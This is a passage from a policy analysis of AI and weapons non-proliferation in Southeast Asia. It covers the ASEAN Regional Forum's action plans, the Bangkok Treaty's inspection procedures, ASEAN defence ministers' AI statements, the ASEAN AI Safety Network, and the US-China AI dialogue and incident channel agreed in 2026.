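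Verification also had its own session, which covered nuclear disarmament and nuclear testing. Worawut Smuthkalin, a Thai diplomat, argued that without verification there is only distrust and suspicion. China's delegate answered that nothing is purely technical and that verification standards should be the same for everyone. That disagreement would be harder to settle for AI, which has no verification standards yet.

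The request for more time on AI seems to have had little effect. The Philippines, Australia and New Zealand co-chaired the 16th non-proliferation meeting in Manila on 19–21 March 2025. According to the support group's report, delegates discussed nuclear disarmament, ways to reduce the risk of conflict, young people's views on disarmament, and space security. The report does not mention AI, but it covers the meeting in only a short paragraph, so somebody may well have raised it.

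Even less is public about the 17th meeting, held in Manila on 13–14 April 2026. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *List of Activities for 2025 2026* (2025) lists the same three co-chairs, and the ministers later included the meeting among the year's activities without describing the discussions. The three countries will also chair the 18th meeting, so the same officials could return to the subject.

Military officials may have paid more attention to AI. The heads of the Forum's defence colleges discussed the influence of "critical technologies" on military leadership in January 2025, and its defence officials discussed the challenges of emerging technologies that May. But no Forum activity since August 2018 has had AI in its title, while seven workshops and training courses have dealt with ferry safety. Ferry safety is a sensible subject in a region of islands, and a forum that needs every member's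 consent tends to favour such subjects because no government has a strategic reason to object to them.

### What the ministers have agreed about AI

The ministers' annual statement has changed very little on AI. The ASEAN Regional Forum (2025) statement refers to "the rapidly changing ICT environment" in its paragraph on ICT, but does not use the term AI there or in its paragraphs on WMD. In July 2026 the ministers kept the ICT sentence almost word for word and added a phrase about the use of AI, but again left AI out of the two paragraphs on WMD.

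Placing AI under ICT assigns it to officials who deal with hacking, online scams and the protection of power grids. This group considered six concept notes for new activities at its 2025 meeting. Officials responsible for export controls or chemical weapons mostly attend other meetings. The ministers called for "cross-sectoral cooperation" on ICT security in general, but the statement contains no request for the two groups to work together on AI and WMD.

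The 2026 WMD paragraphs are also blander than those of 2025, when the ministers noted some participants' concern about declining commitment to non-proliferation and disarmament and called on all countries to keep their promises. The ASEAN Regional Forum dropped both points in July 2026, and its WMD paragraphs do not mention the failed review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty two months earlier.

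The same meeting adopted the *ARF Manila Plan of Action (2026–2036)*, which contains more on AI than the statement does. Two of its 80 "action lines", or short statements of what participants intend to do, mention AI. In one, from the ICT chapter, ministers encourage governments to share information, exchange best practice and build skills to deal with emerging digital threats, "including AI", and to cooperate against criminal and terrorist uses of technology. A government could use this line to raise the false job applications that bring money to North Korea, although the only crimes the line lists are online scams and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

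The other line is in the chapter on non-proliferation and disarmament. Participants are to promote cooperation on "issues of emerging technologies", and the examples are lethal autonomous weapons and AI in the military domain. Both are military uses, and neither covers a civilian model that helps somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. The wording allows for other technologies, so a government could argue that such a model belongs here. Another government could reply that the ministers had only military systems in mind, and under the consensus rule that objection might be enough to end the discussion.

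The line also links the Forum's work on autonomous weapons to the Geneva talks. This suits Russia, though the published text does not show who asked for the wording.

Still, both lines are new. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *ARF Ha Noi Plan of Action II (2020-2025)* (2020), which the Manila plan replaces, has thirteen lines on non-proliferation and none on AI or emerging technology. The Manila plan also has thirteen, with some lines added and others dropped.

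| Subject | Hanoi plan (2020–2025) | Manila plan (2026–2036) |
|---|---|---|
| AI and emerging technology, under non-proliferation | No line | One line, with autonomous weapons and military AI as examples |
| AI, under ICT security | No mention | AI as one of the emerging digital threats |
| Resolution 1540 and export controls | Two lines; help with export controls "where appropriate" | One line on both, without that qualification |
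| Nuclear security | Lines on training centres and on treaties against nuclear theft and terrorism | Neither line kept |
| Unofficial experts | A chapter that includes a procedure for considering their recommendations | General encouragement for experts to contribute |
| Review | In 2025 | In 2031 and 2036 |

The line on export controls may be the most useful for addressing AI-enabled proliferation, even though it does not mention AI. Ministers now say without qualification that they want to develop participants' ability to control exports that could contribute to WMD. They have asked anyone who proposes an activity to name the action line it supports, and officials could cite this one for a workshop on how to treat software, technical advice or published models.

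But implementation is voluntary, and any amendment needs every participant's consent. The plan's preamble promises "specific, actionable and measurable" lines, but a promise to "promote cooperation" on emerging technologies is hard to measure. A single seminar, or even a discussion at a regular meeting, might satisfy it. The support group had proposed a stricter approach in 2025, under which whoever suggested a line should also identify a way to carry it out. Neither line on AI has a named sponsor, a deadline or a first step.

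The next opportunity is the non-proliferation work plan, which participants last updated in 2023. The ministers have told the chairs of each inter-sessional meeting to revise their work plans to match the Manila plan, again by consensus. The Philippines, Australia and New Zealand could use the revision to define "emerging technologies". Singapore, which chairs the Forum in 2027, may have slightly more freedom with the annual statement, because it is formally the chair's. This may help to explain how the statement can express "grave concern" about North Korea's nuclear weapons even though North Korea is a participant. A chair willing to accept some complaints might be able to add a sentence on AI and WMD.

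### CSCAP and the route from experts to officials

In theory, difficult subjects reach the Forum through unofficial experts. The Concept Paper gave this Track 2 role to strategic institutes and non-governmental bodies, including the Council for Security Cooperation in the Asia Pacific (CSCAP), and made the Forum's chair the main link between them and officials. CSCAP works through study groups, including one on biosecurity and another on nonproliferation and disarmament. Its American and Vietnamese committees run the nonproliferation group with money from the Carnegie Corporation of New York.

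About thirty scholars and officials, all in a private capacity, attended the study group's eleventh meeting in Bangkok on 5–6 August 2024. Pacific Forum's *2024 CSCAP Study Group on Nonproliferation and Disarmament in the Asia-Pacific* (2024) summarises their discussion of Resolution 1540, which obliges states to keep WMD from non-state actors. They saw significant progress over twenty years but said weak political will and unclear guidance had held governments back. Some countries were also unsure whether controls on sensitive goods would benefit them economically. A government that lacks the staff or motive to control centrifuge parts is unlikely to make controlling AI models its next priority.

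The group also described two competing approaches to nuclear risk in the region, one based on more openness about arsenals and the other on formal promises not to use nuclear weapons first. Participants thought a regional dialogue could begin to reconcile them. At the end, several people suggested AI as a subject for future work, along with space, cyber security and missiles.

Officials had held their session on AI in Honolulu three months earlier. The Track 2 experts were behind the governments on this subject and did not catch up quickly. At the twelfth meeting, in Seoul on 4–5 September 2025, 23 people from eleven member committees chose quantum technology as their case study of a hard-to-regulate technology.

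Much of what study group members said about the technology also applies to AI. Pacific Forum's *2026 CSCAP Study Group on Nonproliferation and Disarmament in the Asia Pacific* (2025) reports that they found it difficult, perhaps impossible, to identify the points in a fast-moving technology's development where a control would work. They also warned that when only some countries accept controls, the controls are less effective, companies get caught between rival governments, markets fragment, and developing countries conclude that the real purpose is to hold them back. India and Indonesia had made similar complaints to the UN.

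The Seoul group recommended studying what a technology is for in as much detail as possible, so that governments can write narrower rules, which meet less resistance than broad ones. This advice is reasonable for a quantum sensor built for a particular job, but less helpful for a general-purpose AI model, whose developers may not know what people will use it for. A narrow rule for such a model might have to cover particular abilities, such as planning the production of a toxic chemical, and somebody would first have to test for them.

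The Seoul summary covered military AI only briefly. The co-chairs considered the American-led political declaration of 2023 a success because it attracted broad support for keeping humans involved in decisions. By the end of 2025, however, the United States had voted against both UN resolutions on military AI and autonomous weapons. The co-chairs had noticed new American scepticism about nuclear treaties and multilateral non-proliferation, and saw no other country ready to take over Washington's role.

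No Chinese expert attended the Seoul meeting, so an official in Beijing can easily set aside its findings. The summary sets out China's arguments at some length, but they came from participants who had heard them elsewhere. Several member committees had also missed the Bangkok meeting, which made it hard to understand disagreements over sanctions on North Korea. The co-chairs acknowledged both gaps and describe each summary as their own view, not a consensus document.

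The group's experts can put ideas directly to the officials responsible, but those officials have no duty to respond. In Honolulu, David Santoro, president of Pacific Forum and then a co-chair of the study group, spent the first hour of the meeting presenting CSCAP's work on nuclear risk. He asked the Forum to consider whether CSCAP's proposals for notifying missile launches would be practical. He also said China and Russia needed to take part in CSCAP's discussions, and the Chinese delegation replied that it was open to academic exchanges. Santoro later helped run the exercise about the suspicious ship.

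The Experts and Eminent Persons, another group of advisers, have a more formal route. Governments nominate them, and they send recommendations to senior officials and then to the ministers. The Hanoi plan aimed to create a similar procedure through which CSCAP's recommendations could contribute to the Forum's work. But 19 of the 22 lines in the chapter containing this aim were still unfulfilled in 2025. The Manila plan dropped the procedure but retained a promise to strengthen cooperation with CSCAP on non-proliferation and use its work "where appropriate".

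### Whether the Forum only talks

Critics have said for years that the Forum produces little except meetings. In *ARF Must Evolve As It Enters Next Phase*, a report for the Malaysian news agency Bernama, Wan Razali (2025) quoted two academics who value the Forum but made this criticism while the Manila plan was in preparation. James Chin of the University of Tasmania wanted annual reviews tied to outside measures such as the Global Peace Index, with contributions from technology companies and civil society. Phar Kim Beng of the International Islamic University of Malaysia said the Forum had to "deliver tangible results".

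Officials reported in May 2025 that participants in the ASEAN Regional Forum had carried out 56 of the Hanoi plan's 107 action lines. The ICT group had completed all ten of its lines, but the non-proliferation group had completed only five of thirteen, the lowest share of the four groups with published results. The forum's 1995 concept paper suggested a regional centre for reducing the risk of conflict as a form of preventive diplomacy, and officials still listed it as not done thirty years later.

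Even these figures are uncertain, because the Forum keeps poor records of its work. In July 2025 the ministers complained that too few meetings and workshops had produced finished reports, and set a deadline of December. A year later they noted that many reports were still missing and set a new deadline of 1 December 2026. The small ARF Unit in ASEAN's secretariat, which keeps the records, often cannot tell whether a workshop fulfilled part of the plan. Some completed reports are also careless. The final report on Honolulu still contains an instruction to insert a list of panellists. A useful discussion of AI can therefore leave no record for the next group of officials, many of whom will be new to the subject.

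Defenders of the Forum usually argue that it brings together rivals who meet in few other places. India's representative, Rudrendra Tandon, spoke of its "critical relevance" at the senior officials' meeting in June 2026, according to News On AIR's *MEA Secretary Rudrendra Tandon leads Indian delegation at ASEAN Regional Forum meeting* (2026). The exchanges in Honolulu partly support this view. China blamed the Philippines and outside powers for tension in the South China Sea. The Philippine delegate responded by describing water cannon use and collisions at Ayungin Shoal, and China accused Manila of breaking an agreement about building materials. When panellists questioned China's nuclear build-up, its delegate called the modernisation normal. No delegation changed its position, but each government heard the other's case directly, and the report includes both.

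The defence is weaker when some participants do not attend. North Korea sent nobody to Honolulu or to the support group in May 2025. Russia missed Honolulu because its delegate did not get an American visa. It declined to join by video and instead sent written remarks, which Sri Lanka presented. The Forum's one substantial session on AI and WMD therefore took place without the two governments in the region that had most reason to resist any restraint. The delegates who came were often too junior to negotiate. China's most senior delegate was a deputy director, and India sent a first secretary from its embassy in Washington.

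The Forum has occasionally gone beyond discussion. It keeps a directory of officials whom governments can contact about a digital security incident, and the Manila plan provides for a yearly test of whether the connections work. The test is a very limited way to verify that governments have done what they said they would. A similar directory for AI could help in cases such as when one country finds that a model developed in another is producing dangerous instructions.

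The Forum has also addressed export controls before. Participants agreed on best practices for export licensing in 2005 and issued a statement supporting Resolution 1540 in 2007. An updated guide could cover software and AI models without requiring inspections. Australia would be an obvious sponsor, since it co-chairs the non-proliferation meetings and has already made a similar proposal at the UN. Australia would first have to persuade India, Indonesia, Pakistan and China that the guide was not another way to restrict their access to technology, since any one of them could keep the guide off the ministers' agenda.

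## Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone and its agreements on AI

ASEAN's members have accepted much stricter rules among themselves than the wider ARF has ever agreed to. In 1995, the Forum's Concept Paper warned that distrustful governments would resist intrusive mechanisms. That same year, ten Southeast Asian governments signed a nuclear treaty that allows international inspectors to enter a member's territory about six weeks after a neighbour complains. Their agreements on AI are voluntary, set no limits and give nobody the right to check compliance.

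### What the Bangkok Treaty bans

The Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone, or Bangkok Treaty, was signed on 15 December 1995 and took effect in March 1997. It is permanent, and no state can join with reservations, which are exceptions a state claims for itself. Timor-Leste, ASEAN's newest member, had approval to join by July 2024.

The *1995 Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone* (Centre for International Law, 1995) commits its members not to develop, make, acquire, possess, control, station, transport, test or use nuclear weapons. This commitment applies "anywhere inside or outside the Zone". Members must also stop other states from making, stationing, testing or using nuclear weapons on members' territory. Members may run civilian reactors, but may export nuclear material and specialised equipment only under international safeguards.

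The treaty lets each government decide whether foreign ships and aircraft may visit its ports and airfields. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2013) interprets this discretion as covering the passage of ships that carry nuclear weapons. The exception probably made it easier for the Philippines, an American ally, to sign the same treaty as non-aligned Indonesia. The treaty's definition of a nuclear weapon also excludes any missile that can be separated from its warhead, so a member could use AI to improve the guidance of such a missile without breaching the treaty.

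The treaty does not mention AI, but it bans acts regardless of the tools a government uses. A member that used an AI model to design a nuclear weapon would breach the treaty. Another member that lent experts to the effort would also breach it, because members promise not to assist or encourage violations.

The Bangkok Treaty does much less to control other WMD. ASEAN's Charter aims for a region free of all WMD, but the treaty's checks cover nuclear activities and radioactive waste, so a secret biological programme that used AI would fall outside the zone's inspections. ASEAN's foreign ministers acknowledged part of this gap in the joint communiqué of their July 2024 meeting in Vientiane, where they noted that the Biological Weapons Convention is less effective because it has no verification measure (ASEAN, 2024).

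### How members can check on one another

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does most of the routine checking. Each member must conclude a "full scope" safeguards agreement, under which it declares all the nuclear material in its civilian programme. IAEA inspectors then compare the declarations with what they find. Members must also report any significant event that affects the treaty.

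A government with doubts about a neighbour can ask it for an explanation, either directly or through the treaty's Executive Committee, on which each member has one senior official. The neighbour has to supply the necessary information "without delay". If the answer does not satisfy, or if the government prefers to skip this stage, it can request a fact-finding mission:

1. The government tells the committee what it suspects, where, and which part of the treaty is at issue.
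2. The committee has three weeks to decide whether the request is in order or is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision.
3. If the request passes, the committee appoints three IAEA inspectors who are nationals of neither country. It proposes a date no more than three weeks after the accused government receives the request.
4. The accused government must give the inspectors prompt and unimpeded access to the site, though it may protect secrets that have nothing to do with the treaty.
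5. The committee considers the inspectors' report and decides whether there has been a breach.

The committee tries to reach consensus but can decide by a two-thirds majority if it cannot. With ten parties to the treaty, eight would vote at the second step, and six votes would be enough to approve a mission. The accused government may vote on the final finding but cannot veto it, which differs sharply from ASEAN's usual consensus rule.

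Enforcement is weaker because the treaty sets no automatic penalty. If a government turns inspectors away or fails to correct a breach, the foreign ministers meet as the treaty's Commission and choose a response. They can refer the case to the IAEA and, if it endangers international peace, to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Other members may also withdraw after a serious breach.

Members have probably never used the clarification or fact-finding procedures. *Treaty on the Southeast Asia Nuclear Weapon-Free Zone*, an account ASEAN prepared for a UN study, describes the Commission's regular meetings, its five-year action plans and its resolutions at the UN, but mentions no request for clarification or fact-finding mission. Perhaps no member has given its neighbours serious cause for alarm. Without a past case, though, nobody knows whether six Southeast Asian governments would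 vote to send inspectors into another member state.

### Why the nuclear powers have not signed

A protocol to the treaty is open to the five recognised nuclear powers. Each state that ratified it would commit to respect the treaty and never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against a member, or anywhere within the zone. India, Pakistan and North Korea cannot sign it.

The nuclear powers' main objections concern the sea. The zone includes members' continental shelves and exclusive economic zones, which can reach 200 nautical miles from the coast, and states have not agreed on their boundaries in the South China Sea. The nuclear powers also see a possible restriction on nuclear-powered ships. Their third objection, as ASEAN summarises it, is that the protocol would forbid them to fire a nuclear weapon from inside the zone at a target outside it.

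The treaty preserves rights of passage under the law of the sea, which partly addresses the objection about ships. These rights do not meet the demands of a navy that wants its missile submarines to be able to fire from anywhere. Russia, France and the United Kingdom submitted reservations or declarations, and ASEAN continues to ask for signatures without them.

It was easier to get the nuclear powers to sign the protocol to Central Asia's zone. All five signed on 6 May 2014, according to the Peace and Health Blog (2026). There had been a dispute over whether an older defence pact would allow Russia to move nuclear weapons through the region, but submarines were not an issue because Central Asia has no ocean coast.

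ASEAN long wanted the five nuclear-weapon states to sign together, so the most reluctant could hold up the rest. In July 2023 its foreign ministers agreed to explore letting a single power sign if it first assured them in writing that it would attach no reservations. They were still exploring the idea two years later, as Hamzah reported in *ASEAN Welcomes Any Individual Nuclear Weapon States To Sign SEANWFZ Treaty* (2025).

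China has been the most eager to sign. In July 2025 its foreign ministry said it was willing to take the lead in signing, according to ThePrint's *Willing to take lead in signing Southeast Asia nuclear weapon-free zone treaty*. Most of the news about the other nuclear powers came from Malaysia, which chaired ASEAN that year. The Sun Daily's *China, Russia to sign SEANWFZ treaty as US reviews decision* (2025) reported an announcement by Malaysia's foreign minister, Mohamad Hasan, that Russia also intended to sign and that the United States was reviewing the matter. By September he said Washington had begun to express interest in signing without conditions, according to The Sun.

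These reports warrant some caution, because Mohamad had an obvious interest in a success during Malaysia's year as chair, and an intention to sign does not show that Russia has dropped its reservations. China's offer is easier to explain. The protocol would add little to Beijing's long-standing promise never to use nuclear weapons first or against non-nuclear states, and signing first would put pressure on Washington.

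The signatures had not come by the ASEAN summit in Cebu on 8 May 2026. In the chair's statement (ASEAN, 2026), the leaders invited any nuclear power that is "ready and willing" to sign, and promised to keep working on outstanding issues with those that have reservations. They no longer wrote of exploring whether the powers could sign individually, so ASEAN's own hesitation may be over. The treaty's Commission met again on 20 July, according to *Myanmar delegation led by Permanent Secretary of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (Myanmar Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

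In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin jointly declared in Shenzhen that nuclear war must never be fought. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The protocol would cover only one region, but it would bind the governments that ratified it.

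### What the defence ministers agreed in Penang

ASEAN's defence ministers adopted their first joint statement devoted to military AI in Penang, Malaysia, on 26 February 2025. In the three-page text, ASEAN (2025), they commit to promoting accountable and responsible use of AI, helping members with weaker capabilities catch up, building shared knowledge through existing cyber defence bodies, and encouraging the working groups they run with partner countries to take up AI "where appropriate".

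The first commitment has the most definite wording. In it, the ministers agree that "accountability and responsibility can never be transferred to machines", so a commander cannot blame the software for an unlawful attack. But this principle covers only who is held responsible afterwards, and a government could follow it while fielding a drone that picks its own targets.

The ministers mention human control only in the preamble, where they recognise a need for safeguards, some of which should concern "human judgement and control over the use of force". They do not specify what the safeguards are, which weapons they apply to or when a person must be able to intervene. Members that disagree on autonomous weapons, such as the Philippines and Singapore, could therefore agree to this wording.

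In the preamble, the ministers also admit that members' armed forces are already adopting AI. They accept that this could lead to an arms race, miscalculation, overdependence on machines and a lower threshold for conflict. They respond mainly by proposing more cooperation on the technology. The second commitment includes joint research, training and "transfer of technology on mutually agreed terms", and it sets no condition on what a recipient may pass on to others. The statement does not ban or limit any weapon, and it does not require members to report on their systems or answer a neighbour's questions.

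The defence ministers say little about proliferation. They want further assessment of how AI might affect "non-proliferation and disarmament efforts", but they do not mention armed groups, or AI that helps people make chemical or biological weapons. ASEAN's foreign ministers had been more direct seven months earlier. In paragraph 48 of the communiqué dated 25 July 2024, they expressed concern that autonomous weapons could bring an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and "proliferation, including to non-State actors". The defence ministers included the first two risks but not the spread of weapons to armed groups.

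The foreign ministers' warning was a single sentence that proposed no action. Tanamal (2024), in *Southeast Asia expresses concern over ‘arms race’ in region*, put it in the context of the rivalry between the United States and China and the stalled nuclear protocol. The ministers discussed generative AI separately, in the communiqué's chapter on the economy, where they planned a working group on AI governance. Officials who follow one chapter would have no particular reason to consult those who follow the other.

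### Later statements by ministers and partners

The Star's *ADMM adopts Asean observer team, disaster protocol and AI defence statement* (2025) reported that ASEAN's defence ministers adopted another joint statement on AI in defence, among other texts, in Kuala Lumpur in October 2025. Malaysia's defence minister, Mohamed Khaled Nordin, said that the statement balanced innovation with accountability and that AI "must enhance security, not create new risks". His description closely resembles the Penang approach and includes no new limit.

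The ministers took more practical action on the conflict between Cambodia and Thailand. They adopted an ASEAN observer team, which the Philippines later promised to keep going so that it could monitor the ceasefire, according to The Star's *Philippines aims to push for practical defence cooperation for Asean members*. The team depends on the consent of everyone involved. Nobody has proposed anything similar for AI, but the team shows that ASEAN's defence ministries will let outsiders watch their soldiers when the alternative is more fighting.

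In a separate statement that day on ASEAN's political and security plan, the ministers also listed the Bangkok Treaty, which established the nuclear-weapon-free zone, among the agreements that guide their work (ASEAN, 2025). On 1 November they met their eight partners, including China, Russia and the United States. The nineteen governments agreed to share information, train one another's personnel and continue confidence-building measures, according to Malay Mail (2025).

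Disaster relief has been the easiest use of AI to agree on. In November 2025, ASEAN's army chiefs praised AI as a way to make relief operations faster and more accurate in the joint statement from their annual meeting (ACAMM, 2025). A year later, India and ASEAN promised to use AI responsibly and ethically in disaster management, including early warning (IANS, *India, ASEAN commit to ethical use of AI in disaster management*, 2026). These agreements could save lives in a region of typhoons and earthquakes, and they let armed forces cooperate on AI without discussing how they would use it against each other.

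The Philippines listed AI as a key area for defence cooperation when it prepared to chair ASEAN in 2026. But the leaders' statement in May does not mention AI in its paragraph on the defence ministers. Other paragraphs treat AI as a tool for small businesses and health services.

The leaders' agreement, in their economic chapter, to prepare a statement on "strategic trade management" is more promising for non-proliferation. In the region, the term usually refers to controls on goods and technology with military uses. The leaders described the aim as promoting trade and strengthening supply chains, so the statement may contain little about weapons. But it would be a natural place for ASEAN to address software and technical advice that could help a WMD programme.

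### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

ASEAN's leaders created a separate body for AI safety, the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE), at their summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025, a few days before the defence ministers met there. The network is meant to share knowledge, coordinate research and help governments develop safeguards. It supports digital policy officials and works with companies, universities and civil society, according to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*.

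The network is voluntary and non-binding, and its founding declaration in October gave it a mandate before it had a budget or an agreed way of working. The leaders asked ministers to work out how it would operate and find a sustainable way to fund it. They also asked Malaysia, which had led the initiative, to bring a formal proposal to the digital ministers. The first signs of progress would be a budget and agreed procedures, followed by tests of actual models.

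The risks that CADE describes in the declaration include misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven technical capacity, but not weapons. "Cross-border harms" is broad enough that a member could argue it covers a chatbot in one country helping a person in another to make a toxic chemical. But the network reports to digital ministers, whose staff rarely work on chemical weapons or export controls and have even less to do with military AI.

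The network could still be more useful against AI-enabled proliferation than the defence ministers' statements, because the most direct danger comes from civilian models. Digital Policy Alert's *ASEAN Member States adopted Declaration on Establishment of ASEAN AI Safety Network* classifies the declaration under design and testing standards. A shared testing programme could examine whether a model that refuses a dangerous request in English also refuses it in Indonesian, Thai or Vietnamese. The region's governments have more reason to check this than most foreign developers do. Members would have less reason to object to such a programme because no army would have to reveal its systems. The programme would need money, secure ways to share results, and advice from weapons specialists.

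### Whether the zone could be a model for AI

| | Bangkok Treaty (1995) | Penang statement (2025) | AI Safety Network (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding and permanent | Political statement | Voluntary and non-binding |
| Main commitment | Not to make, hold, station, test or use nuclear weapons | To promote responsible use and build members' capabilities | To share knowledge and support safeguards |
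| Ministers in charge | Foreign | Defence | Digital |
| If a member has doubts about another | Right to an explanation and to request inspectors | No procedure | No procedure |
| Outside powers | Protocol open to five nuclear powers | Partners may discuss AI in joint working groups | Partners may collaborate |

In the 1995 Bangkok Treaty, Southeast Asian governments agreed to binding rules and foreign inspectors, and gave up their veto over an inspection. This is good evidence against the common view that they will never accept such terms. But they conceded little, because none of them had nuclear weapons and the NPT already barred them from acquiring any. The treaty mainly added the ban on other countries' weapons, the rules on radioactive waste and the members' right to question one another.

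A comparable ban on military AI would be much harder for governments to accept, because they would have to give up systems that their forces already use or want to buy. Some governments feel threatened by a larger neighbour, and Cambodia and Thailand were fighting each other as recently as 2025. Generals may be less willing to give up software that finds enemy artillery than nuclear bombs they never expected to own.

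The zone also relied on the IAEA, which already had experienced inspectors, accounting methods and safeguards agreements in the region, so member states did not have to create an inspectorate. AI has no comparable agency, and models contain no physical material that inspectors could measure as they measure uranium.

An AI zone would also be difficult to establish because it would depend more on outside countries. Southeast Asian governments can keep their promise not to build nuclear weapons whether or not China signs the protocol, but their exposure to dangerous AI depends much more on what American and Chinese companies release. An AI zone would therefore need commitments from the United States and China. ASEAN has already spent three decades seeking both governments' agreement to the nuclear protocol, which is a much simpler commitment.

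The part of the treaty that would transfer most easily to AI is probably the duty to answer a neighbour's questions, which requires no inspectors and no agreement on how to examine software. A government could give an incomplete or false answer, but doing so would break a legal obligation, and the others would have its reply on record. ASEAN could attach this duty to a narrow promise, such as never supplying autonomous weapons to armed groups. The foreign ministers have already identified that danger, and most members would lose little by accepting the promise, but they would first have to settle their disagreement over how to define the weapons.

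Singapore is in the best position to put forward an AI proposal. In Cebu in late October 2026, it took over as chair of ASEAN's defence ministers' meetings for 2027 (AsiaOne, *Singapore takes over ASEAN defence meetings chairmanship from the Philippines*, 2026). It will also chair the ASEAN Regional Forum (ARF) that year. But it must also steer a new defence framework between ASEAN and the United States while members worry about China's reaction (Cepeda, *Singapore to steer ‘mutually beneficial’ US-ASEAN defence framework amid regional sensitivities*, 2026). Members with close ties to China would be less likely to accept an AI proposal that looked like part of that framework.

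## The United States and China: three summits in 2026

An AI version of Southeast Asia's nuclear-weapon-free zone would need commitments from Washington and Beijing. US President Donald Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. American officials also spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors, "minimum guardrails", and a rule that humans must be involved in major military action. China's published accounts of the summits do not include these three items.

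### What Biden and Xi affirmed in 2024

The two governments' official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 went badly. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame the makeup of the delegations. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The discussion moved from AI risks to politics and trade.

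Six months later, Joe Biden and Xi nonetheless declared that any decision to use nuclear weapons must stay under human control. This remains the clearest limit on AI that leaders of both countries have endorsed. MacCarthy and Schonander note that it was not a formal agreement, and that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Both governments already thought it unwise to let software make the decision. Diplomats negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement, and neither side made any concessions.

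Lora Saalman of SIPRI called the principle an important point of convergence, but saw signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear and related systems, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). The principle allows a government to do this. If software sorts the warnings and an officer has a few minutes to act on them, a human still makes the decision, though perhaps not very independently.

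Biden left office two months after the statement. The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of a newsletter on AI safety in China.

### Beijing, May 2026

MacCarthy and Schonander trace the revival of talks to an announcement by the American company Anthropic on 7 April 2026. Anthropic said that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software flaws, and that it would not release the model to the public. It gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first. By July the project had grown to 150 organisations in 15 countries. None was Chinese, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank's request for access. Chinese officials now had a concrete reason to worry about a foreign model, and American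 officials had to consider what would happen when other developers built something similar.

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May. Afterwards, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". He ranked the AI talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment. His statement about the protocol came closer to a commitment against proliferation than anything else officials said about AI at the three summits, although it concerned the spread of powerful models rather than WMD.

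China's foreign ministry confirmed less. On 19 May its spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. The announcement gave no agenda and did not mention non-state actors. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken vaguely of a "race to the top" on safety.

The two sides differed similarly over the relationship as a whole. Liu's *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* compared the two governments' accounts and found that Washington promoted deals while Beijing promoted a doctrine. Both used the phrase "strategic stability", which in arms control usually means that neither side has a reason to strike first. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) bases the relationship on "fairness and reciprocity", while the Chinese formula in September was "respect,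 fairness, and reciprocity". The extra word probably matters to Beijing, which can treat American technology restrictions or arms sales to Taiwan as disrespectful.

Specialists had modest expectations. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang called the summit "almost unfruitful" for science and technology. Bessent thought AI talks could start within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest, but they started in September.

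### Washington, September 2026

China's commerce ministry said the two sides held the first session during their eighth round of economic and trade consultations, shortly before Xi's visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent used the consultations to press for an incident channel.

This arrangement helps because trade negotiators meet often and report directly to their leaders. But AI could easily be overlooked in an argument over tariffs, and finance officials know little about biological weapons or missile warning systems. In China, the foreign ministry's arms control department is formally responsible for AI. The United States has no equivalent and divides responsibility among the White House, the State Department, the Pentagon and other agencies. MacCarthy and Schonander had warned in July against a repeat of Geneva, and urged both governments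 to send senior officials along with people who understand the models.

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. AI is the seventh item in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents".

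The White House announced the same dialogue and incident channel under different names. Its fact sheet described a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The fact sheet also reported that both sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". China's list of outcomes does not include that agreement and uses "AI" throughout, as Xi did in November.

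Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at nearly everything. The Trump administration uses it for AI in general, so for now the two names probably refer to the same dialogue and the same channel. The difference could still cause a dispute if, for example, a model well below the frontier helped a criminal group attack a hospital network. A Chinese official could call that an AI incident and expect a warning, while an American official who wanted to keep quiet could answer that it had nothing to do with superintelligence.

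Nobody has announced a threshold that would settle such a case. Berkowitz found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) added that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

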